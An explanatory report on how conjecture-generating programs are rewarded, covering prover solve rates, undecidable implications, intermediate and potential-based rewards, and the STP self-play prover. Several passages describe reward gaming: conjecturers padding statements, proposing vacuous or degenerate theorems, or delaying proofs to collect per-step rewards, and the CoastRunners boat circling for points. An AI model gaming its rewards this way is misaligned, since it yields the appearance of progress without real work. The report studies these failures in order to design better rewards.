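# Rewarding Unproven and False Statements in Automated Conjecture Generation

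## What a conjecture generator does and what its prover can tell it

Automated conjecture generation is the use of computer programs to invent mathematical statements, in the hope that some of them are true and worth knowing. The idea predates modern machine learning. In 1996 a program called Graffiti proposed an inequality about the spanning trees of graphs, which stayed open for three decades. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reported that an AI agent had proved it. Many newer programs also learn from feedback. A conjecturer (the program that generates statements) proposes a statement, a prover tries to prove it within a fixed budget, and a scoring rule turns the outcome into a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded statements more common. In this report, "conjecture" means any statement that a program proposes,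 whether true, false or undecided.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) gives an early argument for coupling the two programs. Suppose a prover trains on 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. Before long, every version of the prover can prove the 100 theorems but not Goldbach's conjecture. All versions then score the same, so training has no basis for choosing among them. The prover needs statements slightly beyond its present ability, and someone or something has to invent them. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this general kind, which poses its own conjectures, attempts proofs and uses the outcome to choose what to do next.

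### Twelve statements, once round the loop

A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. It need not obey any further rule, but it may, and four possible rules are:

- the singleton law, x = y, which forces all elements to be equal;
- the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, under which every combination gives the same result;
- the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x;
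- the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.

Suppose the conjecturer picks two different laws from the singleton, constant, commutative and associative laws, and states that every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. It can produce twelve such statements. Five are true, because the singleton law implies the other three and the constant law implies the commutative and associative laws. The other seven are false.

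The conjecturer can be a list of twelve statements, each with a weight that starts at 1, and it draws a statement with probability proportional to its weight. Say it draws "the constant law implies the commutative law". The prover's budget allows one rewriting step and a search through the 16 possible operations on a two-element set. Substituting y for z and x for w in the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, gives x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which proves the statement. The scoring rule gives a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 for anything else, and the update doubles the weight of a rewarded statement. Five of the twelve statements are true, so this update raises the chance that the next draw is true from 5/12 to 6/13.

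Now the conjecturer draws "the commutative law implies the associative law". The prover tries the operation on {0, 1} that gives 0 for 1 ◇ 1 and 1 otherwise. It is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1. This refutes the statement, so it earns no reward and its weight stays the same. After many rounds, the output contains almost no false statements. It has also lost most of its variety, because a statement that has been rewarded ten times has a weight of 1,024, compared with 1 for a statement that has never been drawn.

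In current systems the conjecturer is usually a language model, which writes the statement out symbol by symbol, and the weights are its parameters. The general method is reinforcement learning: a program produces outputs, a rule pays for them, and training shifts the program towards outputs that pay. Write π(s) for the probability that the conjecturer produces statement s, and r(s) for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward,

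J = Σ π(s) r(s),

and in the simplest version each sampled statement moves the parameters by an amount proportional to r(s) ∇ log π(s), the direction that makes s more likely, scaled by what s earned. Since all statements share the same parameters, statements that resemble s become more likely too. Truth does not appear in the formula. It can influence the conjecturer only through r, and r depends on what the prover happened to find.

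Provers in these loops often work in Lean, a proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A user states a theorem and writes the placeholder "sorry" for its proof. The prover replaces the placeholder with a sequence of tactics, which are elementary proof steps, and Lean's compiler accepts the result once no goal remains open. To refute a statement, the prover proves its negation in the same way. AlphaProof, a prover that Tsoukalas and colleagues built into their most capable agent, returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each goal. The usual limit was 400 simulated search steps per goal.

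Because such provers involve chance, a single attempt is weak evidence. The solve rate of a statement is the share of a prover's independent attempts that succeed. If a rule gives a reward of 1 for a proof and allows one attempt, a statement's average reward equals its solve rate. If the true solve rate is p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For a theorem that the prover can prove one time in ten, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time, and even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a solve rate of about 3%.

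A solve rate also depends on the prover as well as the statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their simplest agent 100 attempts at each of nine problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list that a more elaborate agent had already settled. The simple agent settled all nine. With smaller language models and the same number of attempts, it settled none.

### Truth and verdict

A verdict is the result a particular system reached on a statement within a particular budget: proved, refuted or undecided. The statement is true or false regardless of the verdict. The examples in the table come from the Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration that set out in 2024 to settle every implication among 4,694 short laws like the four above. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

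| Verdict | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | "The constant law implies the commutative law": one rewriting step | Impossible, barring an error in the checker or in the formal wording |
| Refuted | Impossible, with the same exception | "The commutative law implies the associative law": a two-element counterexample |
| Undecided | "The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) implies the singleton law", for a prover limited to one step; all known proofs came from computer searches | "Law 1729 implies law 817", during the months before the project found a counterexample |

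Nothing inside the loop distinguishes the two entries in the bottom row. Both get zero if the rule rewards only proofs, and both are rewarded if it rewards whatever the prover fails to settle.

A larger budget moves some statements out of that row. In 2023 Peter Bala conjectured that a certain sequence of factorial ratios satisfies a family of congruences. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on this and several hundred other open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue. One model proved Bala's congruences in a run that cost $130, so a $50 cap on the same run would have left them undecided. False statements can also remain undecided when the budget is small. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2018 that every integer above 1 is a sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a particular form. A model found the counterexample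 800,322,180, which is far beyond the range of a quick check of small cases.

Other statements stay undecided however long the prover runs, including some implications between laws of magmas. By a theorem of Birkhoff, one law implies another exactly when a finite chain of rewritings using the first law turns one side of the second into the other. A program that lists all rewritings will eventually prove every true implication, and a program that lists all finite operation tables will eventually refute every implication that has a finite counterexample. But Bolan and colleagues found about 820 implications that are false in general although they hold for every finite magma, and on these both programs run forever. If the conjecture is meant to cover only finite magmas, it is true, but the rewriting prover still cannot prove it because it does not follow from the first law alone. The proof needs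 a further premise, typically that if a map from a finite set to itself reaches every element, it never sends two elements to the same place.

No procedure can sort the undecided statements in general, because whether one law implies another is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Nor can any computable rule fix in advance how long to wait for a proof. If one could, an algorithm could wait that long and then declare the implication false, which would make the problem decidable. The project could settle its own list because the list is finite and people kept inventing new kinds of counterexample for the difficult cases. They still could not determine whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas, though they suspect that it does not. In richer mathematics, a statement may also be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation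 has a proof, as Adamczewski notes for the OEIS conjectures.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof establishes only that a statement is true. In the twelve-statement example, three of the five theorems assume the singleton law. They hold because a magma with one element satisfies every law, so they reveal nothing about commutativity or associativity.

Of the project's 4,694 laws, 1,496 turned out to be equivalent to the singleton law, though for many of them this is far from obvious. Each implies all 4,694 laws, which makes about 7.02 million true implications, or 86% of all the true implications the project found. A conjecturer rewarded for proved statements could therefore earn a lot of reward by learning to recognise laws that force all elements to be equal.

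Adding the words "with at least two elements" to such a statement makes it vacuous. Its hypotheses can never all hold at once, so the implication is true only because there are no cases to test. Lean accepts a proof of a vacuous statement as it would any other, so a rule that pays for every proof also pays for vacuous statements. Some designers respond by rewarding difficulty or interest as well as proof. Difficulty doesn't reliably indicate value either, since it is hard to prove that the law in the bottom row of the table collapses, and the resulting theory is just as empty.

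### How many statements are true, and how many a prover can settle

The Equational Theories Project gives an unusually clean base rate for true statements, because nobody selected which statements to include. It took every law with at most four uses of the operation and determined, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. Of these 22,033,636 implications, 37.12% are true and the rest are false, and Lean has checked every answer. A generator that proposed these implications at random would be right a little more than a third of the time.

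Most of that third comes from the collapse just described. Among the remaining 15 million implications, which don't start from a law equivalent to the singleton law, only about 7.7% are true. This lower figure is the better guide for a machine conjecturer if its reward excludes degenerate hypotheses; otherwise the higher one is. Neither figure applies to other areas of mathematics, because the share of true statements depends on the language in which the program writes them. Training also changes the share, as intended. A prover in a loop can't be expected to match the project's nearly complete set of verdicts, since the counterexample to "law 1729 implies law 817" alone took several months to find and formalise, and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

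The OEIS conjectures are the better source for estimating how many conjectures a prover leaves undecided. Tsoukalas and colleagues started from 2,649 open conjectures and had a language model choose 500 that looked non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. After translation into Lean, 492 remained. Their agent could try to prove or disprove each one. It settled 44, or 9%, and left the other 448 undecided.

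Newer models have since settled some of that remainder with simpler software. On the same 492 conjectures, Adamczewski found that the best model settled 147 with a cap of $50 per conjecture. On a random 100 of them, with the cap raised to $200, the best model settled 44. Tenfold spending raised the share settled by roughly ten percentage points. The conjectures stayed the same, so the drop in the undecided share from 91% to 56% within a few months reflects better models and bigger budgets.

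Close to half of the conjectures that the models settled in the random sample of 100 were false. That is a high proportion for statements that people had proposed and volunteer editors had accepted into the catalogue. But about a fifth of the 100 were proved, about a fifth were refuted and the rest are undecided, so the true share of false conjectures could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The settled cases are also skewed towards false conjectures, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, whereas a proof has to cover every case. A few of the verdicts apply to a faulty Lean translation rather than to the original conjecture. In a mailing-list discussion of the results, Adamczewski (2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*) advised scepticism about anything settled for less than $5.

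On 17 October 2026, the public database of Erdős problems listed 336 problems as proved, 139 as disproved, 101 as solved in some other way and 645 as open, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of the open problems for difficulty and interest and gave five models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them and the other four models settled none. That left at least 97% undecided for every model, compared with 56% of the OEIS sample, and much of the difference comes from who chose the statements and what they were looking for.

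All of these are human conjectures that had already survived some scrutiny. A conjecturer early in training probably produces far more statements that are trivially true or trivially false, and a prover would quickly settle many of those. But a training loop has to judge thousands of statements and cannot spend $50 on each. The OEIS figures show that a strong prover with a generous budget can still leave a large share of statements undecided, and that among carefully made conjectures, the undecided ones are likely to include many true and many false statements. A scoring rule has to give those statements some score, which may be zero.

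### What a reward can pay for

No scoring rule can pay for truth directly, because a program has no access to it except through evidence. The grounds on which designers can pay for a statement are these:

- form: the statement is grammatical, new, short, or of a shape that the designers favour;
- proof: the prover found a proof;
- difficulty: the prover succeeded in only a few of its attempts, or in none;
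- refutation: the prover found a counterexample or proved the negation;
- fit to examples: the statement holds in every case that a program has computed;
- a judge's approval: a person or a language model rated the statement as plausible, interesting or useful.

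## Why pay for a statement that has not been proved

An intermediate reward goes to a statement before any proof exists, or regardless of whether one follows. A false statement can earn it as easily as a true one, so designers need a reason to pay it. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Proofs are rare.
2. A learner that never receives a reward learns nothing.
3. Some visible features of a statement, such as its length, go with eventual success.
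4. Designers should therefore pay for those features.

Reinforcement learning researchers rely on this argument well beyond mathematics. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward that exactly matches the task is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Such rewards can be hard to learn from, so experts replace them with denser ones found by trial and error.

### How rare success is

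A conjecturer can avoid a shortage of proofs by choosing easy statements, such as implications that start from the singleton law. Proofs become rare when designers exclude trivial and degenerate statements or want theorems of a particular kind.

The best evidence on how rare success can then become comes from a program that solves given problems rather than inventing them. A group presentation consists of generators, such as x and y, and relators, which are strings of generators and their inverses that are set equal to the identity. Some presentations describe the trivial group, which has a single element. In 1965 Andrews and Curtis conjectured that three kinds of move can reduce any presentation of the trivial group with as many relators as generators to the one whose relators are the generators themselves. A move may invert a relator, multiply one relator by another, or put a string before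 a relator and the string's inverse after it. Fagan and McCammond (2026), in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples*, call the conjecture "wide open, likely to be false".

Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2025), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, turned the conjecture into a game in which a program applies moves and wins if it reaches the trivial presentation. They tried 1,190 presentations from a family of possible counterexamples. Their learner solved 431 when attempts were limited to 200 moves and 219 when the limit was 2,000, though the second run had not finished converging. A greedy search, which does no learning and always continues from the shortest presentation it has found, solved 533.

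In *The Two-Hump Problem*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) improved the greedy search and solved 604 of the 1,190 presentations by visiting at most 10,000 positions for each. Raising that limit a hundredfold solved 36 more, and a further tenfold increase solved no others. Success, and so reward, is common on the easy presentations and absent on the remaining 550, which leaves a learner very few of intermediate difficulty to practise on. Nobody knows how many of the 550 have a solution.

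A learner without rewards learns nothing under the simple update rule r(s) ∇ log π(s), because its parameters never change if r(s) is 0 for every statement it tries. But designers can respond by changing the tasks instead of the rewards. Shehper and colleagues raised the limit on an attempt from 200 moves to 1,200 in stages during training, and the learner then solved two presentations that the greedy search had missed. Fagan and colleagues kept almost the same reward, but let their learner make many moves in one step, redesigned its network and gave it more examples of intermediate difficulty. Its best total was 610 presentations, compared with 457 for the earlier design, but it never solved one outside the 640 that the greedy search had already solved.

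### Whether visible features predict success

In the Andrews–Curtis game, the natural feature to reward is shortness, since the goal is the shortest possible presentation. The best reward that Shehper and colleagues found gives 1,000 for a solution. Each step that doesn't reach a solution gets a penalty equal to the length of the current presentation, up to a maximum of 10. All presentations of length 10 or more therefore get the same penalty, so length guides the learner only near the end. They remark that good intermediate rewards are rather hard to provide for this problem.

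The greedy search used only length and beat the learner, which is evidence that length does help. Most of its solutions never lengthened the presentation, and none lengthened it by more than 5. But a search with a fixed budget finds the solutions that its criterion favours. The two presentations that only the learner solved began at lengths 17 and 19 and grew to 29 and 30 before they shrank. A reward for shortness at every step would have discouraged both solutions. One of the two also differs by a single letter from a presentation equivalent to AK(3), the most prominent unsolved case, so similarity in appearance is a poor guide to difficulty here.

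Even a reliable correlation with provability would not settle whether to reward the feature. Designers observe the correlation in statements that were not written to earn a reward. Once they reward length, a conjecturer can earn the reward by adding "and 0 = 0" to whatever it was going to propose, which makes the statement longer without changing whether it can be proved.

### Why not charge for false statements

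A designer who worries about false statements could make them costly. Suppose that a proved statement pays 1, a refuted one costs L, and proposing nothing pays 0. Suppose also that the prover settles every statement. If a statement has a chance p of proof, proposing it pays on average

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). This threshold, which also determines when a language model gains by guessing an answer, is severe for a program that is usually wrong. If its statements have a 5% chance of proof, any penalty above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, makes silence the better choice. A penalty of 0.1 demands a chance of about 9%, and a penalty as large as the reward demands 50%.

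If the conjecturer must always produce a statement, the penalty for unproved ones can push it towards trivial statements. Suppose a trivial theorem, which the prover always proves, earns 0.02, while an ambitious statement with a 5% chance of proof earns 1 if proved. Without a penalty, the ambitious statement is worth more, at 0.05 on average. A penalty of 0.05 cuts that average to 0.0025, and the trivial theorem becomes the better choice. But if all proved statements earn the same reward, the trivial theorem is the better choice even without a penalty, so removing the penalty would not solve the problem.

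The penalty for refuted statements can be higher if undecided statements carry no penalty. If the prover proves 5% of the statements, refutes 45% and leaves the rest undecided, the penalty can rise to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, before the conjecturer would score better by proposing nothing. But the penalty then applies only to falsehoods that the prover can refute, so a conjecturer can avoid it by proposing falsehoods that are hard to refute.

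This does not rule out every penalty. The learner in the Andrews–Curtis game receives a penalty for each unsuccessful step, but it has no move for giving up, so the penalty cannot make it stop trying. A conjecturer that can propose nothing, or something worthless, could avoid a penalty by doing so.

### When it pays to postpone a proof

Paying for unproved statements carries the opposite risk. Suppose that each unproved statement pays r, and that a proof pays R and ends the episode, the series of statements over which the conjecturer's rewards add up. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. A conjecturer with a provable statement available can propose it now and earn R. Or it can propose an unproved statement first and the provable one next, which earns r + gR. The delay pays when

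r > (1 − g)R.

If g = 0.95 and R = 1 (illustrative numbers, not those of any published system), the limit is 0.05. When r is 0.04, waiting one step lowers the total from 1 to 0.99. When r is 0.06, waiting one step raises the total to 1.01, and each further wait raises it again. In an episode with room for 20 statements, the best plan is then to propose 19 unproved statements followed by the provable one, for a total of about 1.12. If the episode has no maximum length, the best plan is never to prove anything, for a total of 0.06/0.05 = 1.2.

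Even a small r can be unsafe, because the limit on r shrinks as g approaches 1. At g = 0.99, the limit is a hundredth of the reward for a proof. The condition also describes only what the reward favours, and a conjecturer cannot hold back provable statements until it has learned which ones are provable.

Aggarwal and colleagues use a reward of this general form in their work on polyhedra, with a small bonus for longer statements and the largest reward for a proof that ends the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same effect in other tasks, where bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which course of action is best.

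### Payments that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra payment that cannot make stalling worthwhile. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each state, and a state here could be the latest statement together with the record of earlier ones. The designers choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′ they then add the reward

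F(s, s′) = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and give the final state a potential of 0. With discounting, the added rewards sum to

[gΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [g²Φ(s₂) − gΦ(s₁)] + … + [g^T Φ(s_T) − g^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = g^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

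The intermediate terms cancel and Φ(s_T) = 0, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner did. The learner doesn't choose its starting state, so the added reward shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, g^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0 and the result is the same.

A time limit leaves a remainder if it stops an episode in a state whose potential is not 0. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds this remainder for a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The remainder there is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

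Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designers know more about the task. A flat reward for long statements is one such reward. Suppose it is 0.01 per symbol, and ignore discounting. A conjecturer that starts from a statement of five symbols, proposes three statements of nine symbols each, and then reaches a proof earns 0.09 for each of the three, or 0.27 in total. A fourth such statement would add another 0.09.

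Now let the potential be 0.01 times the length. The first nine-symbol statement receives a reward of 0.04, and the next two receive nothing. The step that ends the episode subtracts 0.09, so the total is −0.05, and a fourth statement would not change it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the same difference for robots learning to walk, where direct shaping rewards the current value of a feature at every step and the potential-based form rewards improvement.

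A designer can also fix a flat reward of r for every unproved statement by adding a large enough reward at the end. If every state before the end has the potential −r/(1 − g), the formula for F gives each ordinary step a reward of r and the final step an extra r/(1 − g). In the example with g = 0.95 and r = 0.06, the extra reward for the proof is 1.2. Proving at once is then worth 2.2, while waiting one step is worth 0.06 + 0.95 × 2.2 = 2.15. Waiting therefore loses 0.05, the same as with no intermediate rewards. The original flat reward fails because it lacks this final reward, which makes up for the rewards that a proof cuts off.

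The guarantee limits what shaping can do for a conjecturer. If each episode consists of a single statement, F is −Φ(s₀) for every statement, so no potential can favour one finished statement over another. Shaping also cannot correct a poor original reward. If all proofs earn the same reward, a trivial theorem remains as good as a deep one under any potential. A designer who wants longer statements for their own sake has to change the optimal policy on purpose, and the guarantee does not rule out unintended changes that come with it.

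### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reproduces the fault with a few numbers. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step forward earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that repeats them for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If each step back also loses 3, the pair loses 2 in total, as it did before the extra reward. A conjecturer would have the same fault if it were rewarded for each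 symbol it added to a statement but not penalized for each symbol it removed.

The boat in the computer game CoastRunners came closer to stalling. The game awards points for hitting targets along a race course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a trained program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players without having to finish the race.

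DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that is not potential-based. That description fits if finishing the race is the real objective and the targets are meant to help the program reach it. However, the OpenAI researchers used the game's existing score rather than adding points themselves, and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. In both cases the program could collect an intermediate reward repeatedly without completing the task, and a potential-based reward would have cancelled the gain.

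### What later work on shaping has added

Many learners keep Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values come from a potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. The potential therefore works like a first guess at the Q-values, and it can point the learner in a useful direction at the start without changing what counts as success.

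A potential can be a wrong guess without changing which policies are optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes its potentials from a model that interprets images and text. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can also change during training. A conjecturer that revises a statement over several steps could therefore use a rough estimate of provability as its potential. A bad estimate could waste training time, but it would not make it optimal to end on a false statement.

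Attempts to extend the guarantee to arbitrary rewards have been less successful. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, and that in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group instead reduced the shaping reward during training so that it had no influence by the end.

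An unchanged optimal policy also does not guarantee that a learner will find it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on the potential. The navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* shows how a potential can mislead a learner at first. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by the greatest possible distance, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. A step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for reaching the goal are equal, so only the task's own reward separates them, and a learner must find that reward before it can tell which ending is better.

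Many newer systems adjust their shaping signals as they learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods and finds that it is still unresolved how the signal's speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability. The problem is harder for a conjecturer that trains alongside its prover, because the prover's progress also changes which statements earn the reward for a proof.

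## Paying only for statements that get proved

The simplest way to avoid rewarding false statements is to give no reward until the prover has found a proof and the proof checker has accepted it. A false statement can then be rewarded only if the checker makes an error. However, proofs are scarce, which leads other designers to use intermediate rewards. A conjecturer can ease this shortage by learning to propose statements that the current prover can only just prove.

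Dong and Ma (2025) built the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) on this principle. It extends expert iteration, a common way of training provers in which a language model attempts proofs of a fixed set of statements, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those before trying again. Progress stalls once the remaining statements are too hard for the model to prove. Dong and Ma made the same model a conjecturer as well, so that it could supply easier statements to practise on. Their fixed set was mainly LeanWorkbook, which contains about 89,000 distinct problems translated from ordinary language into Lean, without proofs.

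### One round of the Self-play Theorem Prover

The conjecturer first learns its format from libraries of human proofs. Each training example consists of a lemma and two later theorems from the same file whose proofs both use it. The model reads the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and learns to write the second theorem. Self-play then repeats the following round:

1. The program picks a seed, which is a dataset statement that the prover has already proved, together with its proof and one lemma from that proof. No lemma may appear in more than a tenth of the inputs, because a few favourites, such as the fact that squares are never negative, would otherwise dominate.
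2. The conjecturer writes new statements from the seeds. The program keeps at most as many conjectures as there are unproved statements in the dataset.
3. The prover makes K = 32 independent attempts at every conjecture and every unproved dataset statement.
4. The program selects conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight successes in 32 attempts.
5. It drops a conjecture unless a correct proof of it uses the seed's lemma.
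6. It divides the length of each conjecture's shortest correct proof by the length of the conjecture, and drops the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios.
7. It weights the remaining conjectures in favour of those that resemble unproved dataset statements.
8. The model trains on the weighted conjectures, and on correct proofs of statements with a solve rate below 1/2.

A conjecture's final weight acts as its reward, and a conjecture that fails any of the tests gets a weight of 0.

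In the last round of the Lean run, one seed was the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer used it to produce (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved with the same technique. Another conjecture was less of an advance on its seed, which was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The conjecture was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, but the seed already implies that the remainder is 0, except in degenerate cases.

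The length ratio is meant to identify statements that are hard only because they are cluttered. Suppose a conjecture has 100 symbols and its shortest proof has 300, a ratio of 3. If the conjecturer adds 80 symbols of trivial clauses, which take 20 more symbols to prove, the ratio falls to about 1.8. But the filter always removes a fifth of the batch, so if every statement becomes cluttered, most of them still pass. The filter alone therefore cannot prevent a drift into artificial complexity.

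For each of the m unproved statements in the dataset, the program finds the most similar surviving conjecture, judging similarity by the model's internal representations, and adds 1/m to that conjecture's weight. For example, if three of four unproved statements are inequalities closest to conjecture A, and the fourth is about primes and closest to conjecture B, then A gets 3/4 of the weight and B gets 1/4. A third conjecture that is closest to none of them gets no weight, even though the prover has proved it. In practice, the program caps each conjecture's weight at about three times the average. Dong and Ma added the weighting because the conjectures in early runs drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds came from number theory.

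Many of the statements that attract this weight are unprovable. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the statements that remained unproved and found that 13 could not be proved, often because a necessary assumption was missing. The strict rule still prevents a false conjecture from earning a reward, but it rewards true conjectures for resembling false statements. This may do little harm, since a conjecture that restores the missing assumption would closely resemble the false statement.

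### What the system achieved

The Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end, the prover had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook at least once. The previous best result, from another group's expert iteration, was 13.2% (Dong and Ma's conference version gives 13.1%). Because that comparison mixes the effect of the conjectures with other differences between the two systems, Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration themselves with the same number of attempts per round. STP pulled ahead of it as the number of attempts grew.

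STP proved 28.5% of the training statements, many of which cannot be proved. From their sample of 20, Dong and Ma estimate that the highest achievable share is between 38.7% and 68.5%. By that estimate, STP had proved between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the provable statements.

A second run, in the proof assistant Isabelle, shows why the conjectures help. When the model had proved 11.4% of the dataset, it made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements still unproved. Only 131 attempts succeeded, covering at most 0.17% of those statements. By contrast, the model proved at least 47% of the conjectures, which therefore gave it far more to learn from. The run had Isabelle's strongest automatic tactics switched off to save computing time, which made every statement harder to prove.

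Dong and Ma tested whether training on conjectures was useful by retraining the final model with and without the proofs of conjectures. A high share of proved conjectures wouldn't show this, since trivial statements would raise it too. With 128 attempts per problem, including these proofs raised the share solved from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F (school-competition problems in Lean) and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet (university-level problems). The base model had solved 50.4% of miniF2F, so most of the gain there remained without the conjectures. But this comparison understates their contribution, because training on conjectures had already helped the model find the dataset proofs that both versions used.

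Dong and Ma did not repeat the training with individual reward filters removed, so their results support the reward as a whole rather than any one part. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later project that includes Dong and Ma, provides some evidence on the parts. Its conjecturer reads an unsolved problem and writes a simpler, related one. The reward is zero if all eight of the prover's attempts fail, and it also depends on a language-model judge. Without the judge, the system still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the unsolved problems. When the researchers also removed the unsolved problem from the conjecturer's input, the advantage disappeared. The conjecturer still wrote many problems that were difficult for the prover, but practising on them did not help the prover solve the unsolved problems. This suggests that some link to the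 unsolved problems matters, though it doesn't test STP's particular weighting.

STP's benchmark scores were the best among systems that write a whole proof at once, but later systems have far surpassed them. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F and 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. A model trained from the same base by ordinary reinforcement learning had solved 54.9% of miniF2F with the same number of attempts. For miniF2F, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) lists 90.2% for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with 8,192 attempts, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists 243 of 244 problems for Seed-Prover.

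The change on PutnamBench is larger. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 leaderboard, on which STP had solved 8 of 672 problems and the leader, Aleph Prover, had solved 668. By September, five systems had reported solving all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Aleph Prover's developer, Logical Intelligence, reports on its page *Aleph prover* that the system took about six hours and $74 per problem on average. These systems differ from STP in their models, search methods and budgets, so the gap is weak evidence about the strict rule. STP's successor, by Bailey and colleagues, is a closer comparison because it also applies self-play to Lean. It overtook STP after about a million attempted proofs.

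### Hard theorems and false statements both earn zero

Under the strict rule, a true statement with solve rate p gets no reward if all K attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.02, this probability is about 85% with K = 8, 52% with STP's K = 32, and 27% with K = 64. A false statement has p = 0, so it gets no reward for any K. The last column of the table shows the chance that a statement passes STP's solve-rate test, before the other filters apply.

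| Solve rate p | All 8 attempts fail | All 32 fail | All 64 fail | Between 1 and 8 of 32 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false, or beyond the prover) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 85% | 73% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 52% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.4% |

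A statement is most likely to pass the test when its solve rate is about 12%. A true statement with a solve rate of 0.5% fails 85% of the time, so its average reward is much closer to a false statement's than to a moderately hard theorem's.

Failed proof attempts are also weak evidence that a statement is false. Suppose half of the conjectures are false and the other half are true with a solve rate of 0.02. All 32 attempts on a true conjecture fail with probability 0.98^32, or about 0.52, so about a third of the conjectures still unproved are true (0.52/1.52 ≈ 0.34). Even after 64 failed attempts, about a fifth are true.

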